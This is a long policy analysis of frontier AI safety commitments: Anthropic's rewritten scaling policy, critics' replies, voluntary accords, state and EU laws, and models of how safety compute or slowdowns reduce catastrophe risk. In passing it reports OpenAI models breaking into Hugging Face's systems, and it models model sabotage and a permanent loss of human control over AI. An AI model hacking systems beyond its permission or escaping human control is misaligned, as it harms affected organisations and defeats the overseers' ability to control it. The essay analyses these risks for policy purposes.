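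Anthropic's employees often made the promise sound firmer than that. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger Mowshowitz (thezvi), collects examples. Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, as Ulysses' sailors bound him so that he could not steer towards the Sirens.

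### The rewrite of February 2026

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0, which separates what the company will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Many of the old requirements are now in the second group.

| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| **If required safeguards are missing** | Pause training or delay release | No commitment to pause |
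| **If rivals have weaker safeguards** | Start from strong safeguards, with the option of lowering them | Start from weaker safeguards, and strengthen them if rivals do or if Anthropic has a clear lead |
| **Protecting model weights from hostile states** | A requirement at a higher safety level | A recommendation to the industry |
| **If a model could do an entry-level researcher's job** | Make a case that the risks are acceptable | Threshold removed |

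Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place. It still promises at least its third-level protections for models that pass its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. It also added a clause that could strengthen its safeguards in response to competitors. If there is strong evidence that a rival has a more effective safeguard, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, provided the cost is similar.

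Anthropic also changed the list of dangers, adding sabotage by a model with access to sensitive systems and removing radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Williams and Freund, it did not explain the removal.

To make up for the lost commitments, Anthropic introduced two kinds of public document. One of these, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals for the coming months and years, and the company will publicly grade its own progress. For example, it wants automated attacks on its own systems to find more flaws than the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme do. It also wants to keep central records of all its critical development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. Anthropic says these goals are not "hard commitments", though it accepts that missing them would reflect poorly on the company.

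The second kind of document, the Risk Report, comes out every three to six months. It covers released models and internal models that pose significantly more risk than the released ones. Anthropic must explain what the models can do, how they might cause harm, how well its safeguards work, and why it decided to go ahead. If it went ahead partly because other companies' models already make the world dangerous, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

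Outside review of the reports is mandatory only when the public report is heavily redacted and the model can replace or dramatically speed up large, top-tier research teams in fields that matter to international security. A separate outside reviewer checks once a year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures.

So Anthropic could now report that the risk is unacceptably high and release the model anyway, without breaking its policy. In April it clarified that it could still choose to pause, but that did not change this, because a company never needed a policy to allow it to pause.

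### Why Anthropic changed its mind

Anthropic mainly argues that one company can't keep the risk low alone. If it stops and less careful developers carry on, it loses its lead and much of its ability to do safety research, and the world may be no safer. Time inconsistency is especially severe here because a developer loses more by pausing as its rivals get closer.

Anthropic's other reasons have more to do with how hard the promise was to apply. The company found that models could approach a threshold without anyone being able to tell whether they had crossed it. It supported a laboratory trial to find out how much its models helped with biology, but such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the end. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but uncertainty about whether a model had crossed one would not persuade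 them. The federal government had also shown little interest in safety rules.

The later safety levels might have been impossible to reach. Anthropic cites a report in which the think tank RAND judged that protection against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the later levels to be easy to meet, but said this would go against the spirit of the policy.

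Williams and Freund think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the clause and paused, at the risk of falling behind. It could have kept the clause and used the exception to avoid pausing. Or it could have dropped the clause openly, as it did. They prefer the last option, partly because the exception would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that its contribution to the danger was small.

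Every developer can make that argument. If five developers each add 2 percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe, each can truthfully say that stopping alone would reduce the risk only from 10% to 8%. If all five reason this way, none of them stops and the risk stays at 10%.

### The critics' replies

Few of the critics whom Mowshowitz quotes wanted Anthropic to keep the old policy exactly as written. Habryka calls it "obviously unworkable" and says the company should never have published it. He thinks Anthropic was right to abandon the policy, but that people should still hold the company responsible for breaking its promise. Mowshowitz agrees, and gives Anthropic credit for admitting the change before the clause applied.

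Their main complaint is that Anthropic had already benefited from the promise. People took jobs there, or stopped criticising the company, partly because they believed it would stop development if it had to. Ruben Bloom, another critic, recalls Anthropic employees telling him in 2022 that the company would not push forward the frontier of AI capabilities. When it did, they pointed to the scaling policy instead. Mowshowitz concludes that outsiders should now treat the company's commitments as statements of intent.

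He also thinks the new competitor conditions are much looser than the old exception. Under version 2, Anthropic could lower its safeguards only once a rival had passed a threshold or was about to, but now Anthropic can pass it first. He worries that Anthropic could excuse almost any release by pointing to a worse company.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, replies that nobody knows enough yet to choose binding commitments wisely, so a company that makes them will regret some. There is a lot of truth in this, but as Mowshowitz notes, anyone who doesn't want to be bound can say the same, and it would count against nearly every outcome commitment about future AI. The argument better supports promising less, or promising things that will still make sense if the technology develops unexpectedly.

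Others defended the change on strategic grounds. The researcher known as davidad wrote that voluntary slowdowns made sense in 2024, when they might have led to an international agreement, but no longer did. Sam Bowman of Anthropic agreed with part of this and said the company had misjudged what the political environment would be by 2026.

Williams and Freund were rather negative about the update at first but became more positive as they studied it. They worried less than other critics about the pause commitment because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. But they think that if regulation is the only solution to the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for it than it had been.

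The old policy worked for a while. Anthropic credits it with the third-level protections, which it says came at a reasonable cost. As Kydland and Prescott's theory predicts, the company kept the promise while it was affordable and rewrote it when it saw that the next levels might not be affordable.

Mowshowitz promised to publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at a significant cost. The six-week delay in November might count, but even if it does, it is evidence about Anthropic's managers, since no written clause required it.

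### Silent failures and open ones

A spending pledge is usually much easier to abandon quietly than a pause clause. A company can trim its safety budget a little every quarter without making any single decision that looks like a breach. The public learned of a shortfall in OpenAI's 20% pledge only after the company's researchers talked to a reporter. To abandon a pause clause, a company must either rewrite a public document or release a model that everyone can see.

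But a pause costs far more when it applies. In the table, which uses invented figures, a company that cares only about money loses $1 billion in trust if outsiders learn that it has broken a promise.

| Promise | Cost of keeping it | Chance that outsiders learn of a breach | Expected cost of breaking it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending pledge without an audit | $500 million | 20% | $200 million | Broken |
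| Spending pledge with a good audit | $500 million | 90% | $900 million | Kept |
| Pause while rivals continue | $6 billion | 100% | $1 billion | Broken |
| Pause while rivals also pause | $500 million | 100% | $1 billion | Kept |

An audit is enough to make the developer keep the spending pledge, as long as it would catch a breach more than half the time. An audit wouldn't help enforce the pause, because everyone would already notice a breach. To keep the developer to the pause, there must be either a penalty above $6 billion or an agreement with rivals that lowers the cost of pausing.

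Pause clauses can also fail unnoticed if a developer never declares that a model has crossed a threshold. Hubinger predicted a substantial chance that Anthropic's commitments would at some point force it to pause. Habryka set up a prediction market on the question, and by April 2026 the market probability was about zero, although Anthropic's models had become much more capable.

### The wider record

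Other developers have also retreated from their commitments. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published its latest AI Safety Index. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated commitments to pause near danger thresholds, which the reviewers called "moving the goalposts".

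Williams and Freund had feared that other companies would use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse. The index is consistent with that fear but doesn't confirm it, since OpenAI had loosened its own framework in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's change.

Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. The reviewers relied mostly on public documents, plus a survey that five of the companies completed. None of the three that failed answered the survey, so their grades may partly reflect how little they disclose. Mistral also objected that the method penalises developers who publish their models' weights and leave safety controls to the businesses that use them.

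The overall grade is a poor measure of whether a company keeps its word. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the same edition that criticised it for weakening its pause commitment. The institute has also long argued for drastic action on AI, and several reviewers share its concerns, which could affect the grades. But anyone can check whether a company has removed a pause clause by comparing the old and new documents.

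*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a detailed rubric to score 16 companies' publicly disclosed behaviour against eight commitments they had made to the Biden administration. The commitments, which companies began making in July 2023, covered matters such as testing models before release and protecting model weights. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

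A zero on this scale means the researchers found no public evidence. A company with excellent security that said nothing about it would score the same as a company with no security. The study therefore shows that outsiders couldn't tell whether companies had kept most of their promises, but not how many promises they broke.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for severe risks. They also promised not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds. Four more companies joined later, and 12 of the 20 had published frameworks by the end of 2025.

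Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored those 12 in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. The scores measure the quality of the written promises, so a company could score well and still ignore its framework. A weak framework is also easier to follow, so a company that breaks few promises may have promised little.

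### The White House accord

Six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with President Trump on September 29, 2026, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give their oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking other systems, hire independent auditors, and have a board committee review the results. The accord requires less than the Seoul commitments did, since it contains no threshold and no promise to pause.

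Nobody announced a way to enforce the voluntary accord on AI standards between Trump and AI leaders. Trump said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Rivals have a motive to expose one another, but they can't inspect one another's systems, and each has something to lose if all of them come under close scrutiny.

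The government created the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, to oversee the accord. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, reports that it has no statutory authority. In early December it agreed the accord's first deadlines with the companies. A company can meet the December 31 deadline for hiring an auditor just by signing a contract. The January deadline for a board review is even weaker, because companies only "aim" to hold the meeting by then, according to Stan (2026) in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*.

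The companies will probably meet these deadlines, because doing so requires little new work. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) note in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to.

Companies may keep a voluntary promise if they expect that breaking it will lead to a law, as India's large companies had reason to expect. The accord's signatories agreed that it "may make sense to codify these steps" over time. But on the day they signed, Trump promised never to stifle the technology, which made the threat of a law much less believable.

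Lawsuits may worry the companies more. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action under a California computer fraud law over the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in the prospectus for its stock market listing. However, these penalties follow only after harm has occurred, so a developer that breaks a safety promise and is lucky enough to cause no harm pays nothing.

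### What the law adds

Some of the voluntary promises have become legal duties. Anthropic says its policy, and those rivals wrote in response, helped shape the laws in California, New York and the European Union that require developers to have safety frameworks. The policy may therefore have helped to bind the industry, even though it failed to bind Anthropic.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents within 15 days, and protect whistleblowers. The law gives a written promise some legal force, because the state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow its own framework. But the developer chooses what to promise, and the law allows a rewrite like Anthropic's if the developer publishes the new version and its reasons within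 30 days.

A developer can also leave its boldest promises out of the document that covers its legal duties. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for its statutory duties, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the act covers large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and the fine for a first violation can reach $1 million.

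For a company at that revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, or about 18 hours' worth. The leading developers are much larger. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July. At that rate, they take in $1 million about every five minutes.

A small fine can still accompany a large change in behaviour, as it did in India. A legal duty gives a company's lawyers a reason to object when managers want to cut corners, and a finding that the company broke the law is more embarrassing than a critic's blog post. These pressures may be enough to make a developer report an incident on time, but they are very unlikely to make it accept a pause that costs billions.

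Unlike the other two states, Illinois requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that its law, signed in July 2026, is the first in any state to do so. The audits start in 2028. If AI progress continues at its current speed, the first models audited will be very different from the ones that prompted the law.

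The European Union has the closest thing to a legally required conditional pause. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, and a code of practice published in 2025 sets out one way to comply. A developer that signs the code agrees to define in advance which risks are acceptable, and to go ahead with a model only if its risks meet that standard. The developer writes the standard, and signing is voluntary; Meta refused in 2025. But fines under the Act for these developers can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, 3% is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times New York's maximum for a first violation.

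None of these laws requires a developer to spend a fixed share of its resources on safety. The EU code comes nearest, because signatories agree to give the people responsible for managing risk appropriate staff, money and computing power. But the code sets no amounts, so a developer could argue that almost any budget is appropriate. A company can therefore cut its safety share from 10% to 2% without breaking any of these laws, unless it has promised otherwise in its own framework.

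The sponsors of the three state laws don't think the laws have solved the problem. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, September 3, 2026), they called on the developers to negotiate a joint framework for slowing down that third parties could verify. They wrote that coordinated efforts like this are "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing such a catastrophe". A joint framework would address Anthropic's main reason for dropping its pause commitment, since a company that stopped would lose much less ground to its competitors if they had to stop too.

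## How far extra spending or extra time makes AI safer

The state legislators asked developers for a slowdown that outsiders could verify. Suppose the developers agreed, also pledged a third of their research budgets to safety, and fully kept both promises. AI would become much safer only if the extra resources and time produced more knowledge about how to make AI safe, and if developers used that knowledge in the systems that could do serious harm.

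Spending more on safety research may not make AI safer, because the research can fail or the developer can choose not to use the results. A developer could spend heavily on interpretability and find nothing that works on its newest models. It could also find a reliable way to detect deception but leave it out of its products because the method doubles their running costs.

### What a larger share of compute would buy

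*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a simple formula in which research progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by compute to the power 0.45. Labour includes both people and AI. Neither labour nor compute is much use alone, because researchers need chips to test their ideas, and chips are of little use without good ideas to test.

Tadepalli takes the formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Greenblatt proposed the exponents for capabilities research, and nobody has shown that they hold for safety research, so applying them to safety is only illustrative.

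Suppose a developer raises the safety share of its research compute from 6%, Anthropic's figure for a week in July, to 33%, without moving any staff. Safety researchers get 5.5 times as much compute, so they work about 2.2 times as fast (5.5^0.45). The company's other research drops from 94% of the compute to 67% and slows by about 14% (1 − (67/94)^0.45). The table also shows smaller increases and a case where the developer moves people as well as compute. The developer has 1,000 researchers, 100 of them in safety at first.

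| New safety share of research compute | Speed of safety research | Other research |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 1.4 times | 3% slower |
| 20% | 1.7 times | 7% slower |
| 33% | 2.2 times | 14% slower |
| 33%, with 200 safety researchers | 3.2 times | 20% slower |

The first 6 extra percentage points of compute speed up safety research almost as much as the last 13. Even so, a 33% share looks worthwhile on these numbers. A year's worth of the developer's other research would take 14 months, but in that time its safety researchers would do work that used to take them 30 months.

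How much faster research helps depends on how hard the problems are. A problem that would have taken four years would take less than two, but one that would have taken twenty would still take nine, which may be too late.

### Chips, people or ideas

A common objection to spending pledges is that safety research is short of talented people or good ideas, and that money can't quickly buy either. The formula partly allows for this, since it gives labour slightly more weight than compute. But it also assumes that extra compute can always partly make up for a shortage of people. That assumption fails if somebody has to think of each experiment before a chip can run it, because extra chips would soon sit idle.

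The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another, and in this formula it is 1. If it were 0.5, with everything else unchanged, 5.5 times the compute would make safety research only 1.6 times as fast, and no amount of compute could make it more than 1.8 times as fast. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) studies the same issue in capabilities research and concludes that AI progress can accelerate itself explosively only if compute and labour can easily replace each other. The evidence on whether they can is weak.

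OpenAI's Superalignment team gives some support to both sides. Jan Leike thought the team had to solve a research problem before it could use a huge amount of compute, but a source who knew the team's work said that a lack of chips held back its more ambitious ideas. A developer can check which problem it has by looking at how its safety researchers use their chips. If they have good experiments waiting for chips, it needs to give them more compute. If their chips are idle, it should hire people or look for a better research plan.

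AI agents are changing this because they supply labour. In the Redwood Research post *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt considers AI that is as useful as having every technical employee work four hours for each hour they now work. He thinks Anthropic's AI is very unlikely to have reached that point. If it did, the formula implies that research would go about 2.1 times as fast, nearly the same gain as going from 6% to 33% of compute. But capabilities researchers would get the same help, so safety research would not speed up relative to theirs.

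Agents also run on chips, so a safety team with more compute can run more agents. In the extreme case where agents do all the work and run on the team's own chips, 5.5 times the compute would also provide 5.5 times the labour, and research would go 5.5 times as fast. The objection about talent therefore gets weaker as agents improve, though it will probably last longest for research where good results are hard to tell from bad ones.

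Tadepalli's main argument suggests that compute matters a lot even when AI labour is plentiful. METR attributed about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. Tadepalli replies that a company has a strong incentive to buy its researchers more compute when they become more productive, and that AI's share falls below half once this is taken into account.

### When safety work speeds up capabilities

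Another objection is that some safety research also makes models more capable, so funding more of it could bring dangerous models sooner. Developers and auditors already struggle to classify such work. The formula gives a rough estimate of how much harm this research might do.

If each unit of safety compute helps capabilities half as much as a unit of capabilities compute, a developer that raises its safety share to 33% by taking compute from capabilities research slows its capabilities work by about 7% instead of 14%. The shift would speed up capabilities only if safety work improved models more per unit of compute than capabilities research does, which could be true of a few very useful techniques.

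The objection is stronger if the developer takes the same amount of compute from its customers instead of from capabilities research, because capabilities progress then becomes about 6% faster. Who gives up the compute therefore matters a good deal, but developers rarely specify this in their safety pledges.

### From safety research to catastrophe

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan's model of how one developer divides its compute, includes the danger of a catastrophe, which the labour-and-compute formula leaves out. A catastrophe here means a permanent loss of human control over AI. The model covers a period of rapid progress that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

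At full speed the period lasts 18 months. The developer's compute doubles every six months, with 50% going to capabilities research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. At any moment, the danger is

(danger from running current models + danger from building stronger ones) × e^(−S),

where S is the stock of safety knowledge. A year of research at the 5% share adds about 1.03 to S, which cuts every later danger to about 36% of what it would have been.

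Gan is fairly pessimistic about how much extra compute helps. In Gan's model, half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, because developers learn some things just by studying the models they have released. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute. Nearly tripling that share from 5% to 14.8% therefore makes learning only 36% faster, compared with about 63% under Tadepalli's formula.

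At full speed, the probability of catastrophe over the whole period is 75%. It falls to 51% if customers give up 11.5% of the service they would have received and the developer uses the freed compute for safety at the best times. If the probability at full speed is 25%, the same policy lowers it to 14%. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the danger added up over the period, and the policy roughly halves H in both cases. In the first case, H falls from about 1.39 to about 0.71. In the second, it starts lower, so halving it lowers the probability by fewer percentage points.

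These probabilities are outputs of a model, not forecasts. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the group that published Dean and Larsen's proposal, and treats it as the top of a range. The strength of safety research is also an assumption. Gan set it so that a 12-month pause at the start of the period would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, a figure taken from the group's guess about what strict government limits on risk could achieve. Because Gan assumed that safety research works, the model can't show that it does. The model is more useful for working out when to spend and who should pay.

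The best plan gives safety more than a third of all compute at the start and lowers that share back to 5% by the halfway point in capability, which arrives after about 15 of the 18 months. Three quarters of the danger comes after that point, and knowledge gained early protects against all of it.

### Who should give up the compute

Taking the compute from customers doesn't change when better models arrive, but each percentage point taken from capabilities research delays the end of the period by about three days. The delay reduces danger by giving safety researchers more time before stronger models arrive, but adds danger because the developer runs already risky models for longer. With Gan's numbers, the first effect is larger, so taking a point of compute from research reduces danger about 25% more than taking it from customers.

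But customers also lose from the delay, because they wait longer for better models and for the compute that capabilities research will no longer need when the period ends. Gan finds that if customers could use nearly all of that compute straight away, the compute for extra safety work during the period should come entirely from their share. If they couldn't use it, some should come from capabilities research too. The answer changes when customers' share of compute after the period is about 64%. It also depends on how much is given up, because each further cut hurts customers more as their compute shrinks, and taking compute from capabilities research then does less harm.

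According to Anthropic's documents for its stock market listing, paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its spending on compute in the first half of 2026, so at least 73% went to research, model development, internal use and free users. In Gan's model, the resources for extra safety should come from capabilities research once that research takes more than 64% of compute. Gan therefore concludes that Anthropic should slow its capabilities work before it rations its customers further. This is plausible but not certain, because the 73% includes free users and internal use, and the research share could be below 64%.

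### How the results move with the assumptions

Some of Gan's assumptions matter much more than others. In all the cases in the table, the risk at full speed is 75% and customers pay for the extra safety work.

| Case | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| No extra safety compute | 75% |
| A constant safety share of 14.8% | 58% |
| The same cost to customers, with the best timing | 51% |
| Three times the cost to customers, with the best timing | 36% |
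| A constant share, if the danger continues after the period | 99% |

The last row is the most worrying. Gan's main results assume that the danger ends once AI surpasses human scientists, perhaps because an AI that people still control at that point can help them control the next one. This is a very large assumption, because many people who worry about AI think AI will be most dangerous when it is smarter than everyone. If the danger continues, about four fifths of it comes after the 18 months, and a moderate amount of safety research during those months hardly changes the outcome.

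A regulator who fixes a safety share before knowing how safety research works loses little if safety work doesn't also advance capabilities. The probability of catastrophe is then at most 0.15 percentage points higher than with full knowledge. The increase can reach 5.9 points when safety work does advance capabilities, because the fixed share is too small. Customers give up less when safety work also improves models, so a regulator who had known about this effect would have required a larger share.

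### Getting the knowledge into use

In Gan's main case, whatever safety researchers learn immediately protects every later model and keeps its full value as models get stronger. In practice, developers first have to test a new method, pay for it and put it into their systems. A method that catches deception in today's models may also fail on a model that is better at deceiving.

A company's safety spending could do much more good if the company published the results, because other developers could then use them. Suppose three companies each contribute a third of a 25% risk of catastrophe, and one of them discovers a method that halves its own contribution. The total risk falls to about 21% if only that company uses the method, but to about 13% if all three do. A spending pledge could require companies to publish the results of the safety work it funds.

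Amodei thinks competition can make rivals adopt safety practices, which publishing them does not. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. After a few recruits do this, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practices. He calls this a "Race to the Top". He admits that it works better for a leading company, and staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

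In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the account of how Anthropic's example draws other companies into a race towards better safety practices. He dislikes the bargain, because the same example also draws them into a race towards superintelligence, and he thinks even Anthropic's safety practices are far from good enough.

An outcome commitment can require a developer to use what it knows, as Anthropic's policy did with the third-level protections for Claude Opus 4. This is an advantage over a spending pledge, which funds research but lets whoever runs the product decide whether to use the results.

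### What developers would do with more time

Amodei thinks it made little sense to slow down in 2023, because nobody had a good answer to "what would you do with the extra time?" Models then couldn't act coherently in the world and weren't capable of much deception or hacking. He compares studying their alignment to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Current models can do all these things, so researchers can study how they go wrong. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to improve alignment.

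In 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, the company tested Astra for the same behaviour and found none. It could hardly have studied that behaviour in a model incapable of it. But fixing one known fault is much easier than making a far more capable model trustworthy.

Critics doubt that a year or two would be enough. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, but doesn't really argue, that competent work and moderate caution can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks making them that small would take many years of slower progress, and doesn't believe researchers are a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI's help.

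In Gan's model, slowing capabilities research would increase the danger if safety research were less than about a sixth as productive as Gan assumes. Developers would spend longer running risky models and learn little from the extra time.

A slowdown also gains less time than one might expect. In the same model, halving capabilities research delays the end of the 18 months by only 4.1 months, because the developer's compute keeps growing. Without that growth, the delay would be 7.5 months. Lifland estimates that the 60- to 90-day waiting period Amodei wants the law to require would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Dean and Larsen think their cap of 15% on capabilities compute would gain more time, about a year.

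Some of the gain could also disappear later. Windfall Trust's *Brief #14* reports the researcher Tom Davidson's fear that developers who hold back their algorithms while their compute keeps growing will build up "dry tinder". If the agreement then collapsed, progress would be far faster than if nobody had slowed down. Gan's model doesn't fully capture this problem, because in it the danger of building a stronger AI doesn't depend on how quickly the developer builds it.

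The most common objection to slowing down is that rivals would catch up, which was also Anthropic's main reason for dropping its pause commitment. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies a similar model to three competing labs, where a catastrophe at one ruins all three. In this model, if one lab slows down, its rivals also slow down, but by less, and the risk falls much less than it would if a common rule bound all three.

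In that paper, extra time reduces risk far more than extra spending. Requiring every lab to spend 25% of its compute on safety while they continue to race cuts the risk from 75% to 53.6%. A shared limit on capabilities research extends the 18 months to 69 and cuts the risk to 4.1%. But the second result depends on safety researchers learning as much in the sixty-ninth month as in the first, and on the same rule binding every lab for almost six years. If the researchers ran out of good ideas after two years, most of the extra time would be wasted.

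Foreign rivals are harder to bind. Amodei believes that coordination among companies in democratic countries could gain useful time without giving up the American lead. IFP recommends extending that lead with tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. Lifland thinks the lead over China is much shorter than the slowdown he considers necessary, so the United States would probably need an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the offer of an agreement was serious.

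Others distrust the people who would manage the slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning it and asks whether the industry should regulate itself. A leading company has a lot to gain from a rule that keeps every company in its current position, which is a good reason for somebody else to write the rule. Amodei may still be right about what researchers could do with the time. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* questions more broadly whether slowing down would do more good than harm, especially if governments regulate badly.

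Dean and Larsen would use the time differently from Amodei. They think the year gained from their cap would most likely be too short to prevent AI from taking over, so they would use it to put a longer-lasting agreement in place. A year may be enough for that, even if it is far too short to solve alignment, but only if governments start negotiating near its beginning.

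## Commitments that tie resources to capability

Several proposals from 2026 make a developer's use of compute depend on what its models can do, or on whether its safeguards work. They are a middle option between a fixed safety share and a conditional pause. A fixed share stays the same however dangerous the developer's models become. A conditional pause responds to danger, but it requires nothing until a model crosses a threshold, and then it requires so large a sacrifice that the developer may rewrite the promise instead.

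### A safety share that rises with capability

In a November 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) called on AI companies to commit a quarter of their compute to safety by the time their models reach a certain level of ability. The share would keep rising as models improved further. If the companies wouldn't volunteer, ptd wanted people to push for government pressure on them.

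The trigger is a score of 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number. Epoch AI fits a curve to each benchmark that predicts how well a model of a given ability will do on it:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores rise with ability. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 160 and an a of 0.2, a model with an ability of 160 would get half the answers right, one at 170 would get 88%, and one at 180 would get 98%. Above that, the benchmark hardly distinguishes between models, and harder benchmarks are needed. Epoch estimates the abilities and difficulties together, so it can compare two models tested on different benchmarks if the results overlap enough.

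The scale is arbitrary and has no maximum. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150.

ptd took both numbers in the proposal from nuclear power. Nuclear plants often put at least 20–30% of their capital costs into safety, and 25% is the midpoint. The worst nuclear disaster, Chernobyl, did about $700 billion of damage. The most damaging AI attack so far was arguably the 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, at roughly $3–6 billion, when the strongest public model scored 169. ptd then assumes that danger doubles with every 5 points on the index.

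If the hack cost $4.5 billion, Chernobyl did about 156 times as much damage, which is 7.3 doublings. At 5 points per doubling, that adds 36 points to 169, giving 205. So a company would start spending like a nuclear plant once its models could do as much damage as a nuclear plant can.

The 5-point assumption is the weakest step, and ptd calls it heavily simplified. It comes from Epoch's observation that when the index was launched, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task an AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. A model that can work on its own for twice as long isn't necessarily twice as dangerous. The table shows how far the trigger moves under other assumptions.

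| Points for danger to double | Trigger | Date at 14 points a year | Date at 28 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 191 | Early 2028 | Mid-2027 |
| 5 | 205 | Early 2029 | End of 2027 |
| 10 | 242 | Autumn 2031 | Spring 2029 |

The dates are calculated from the record score of 174 that Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Reaching 205 would take another 31 points, or about 2.2 years at the rate of 14 points a year that Epoch measured for the best models from September 2024 onward. Progress may have sped up since. Epoch's trend line was at 168 in mid-November, and 174 was at the top of its predicted range. The best model of the previous summer, released in June, scored 162.5, so the record rose at about 28 points a year over those five months. That is too short a period to establish a new trend, but if the faster rate continues, a company planning for 2029 could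 be a year late.

A bigger problem with the nuclear comparison than its arithmetic is that a nuclear plant's safety budget buys equipment that engineers already know how to build and that the plant needs to get a licence. The 25% is the cost of meeting those requirements. No regulator would approve a reactor without emergency cooling, however much its owner had spent on other things. If anything, the comparison supports requiring specific safeguards, whatever they cost.

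It also barely covers the danger that most worries many AI researchers. The AI Futures Project estimates that AI will outperform top human experts at about 210 points. Under ptd's doubling rule, such a system would be only twice as dangerous as one that could cause a Chernobyl. Someone who thinks it could take control from humanity will find that absurd. They will also want the safety work to start long before 205 points, since AI gaining 14 points a year would reach 205 only four months before 210.

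ptd largely agrees, and says that asking for 25% so late "seems like a bad joke" beside stricter plans. The argument for it is that companies might actually accept it, and that it would set a precedent for something better. That is a decent argument, since nobody has yet tested whether a developer will let an outside number decide how it uses its chips. It would be stronger if the first step came at 180, while the staff who made the promise were still likely to be there.

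### The index as a trigger

One advantage of an index over the thresholds that developers write for themselves is that developers usually want a high score, because customers compare models by their scores. A developer that did badly on purpose to avoid a safety duty would lose sales. This pressure doesn't apply to models that a company uses only internally, so someone else would have to test those.

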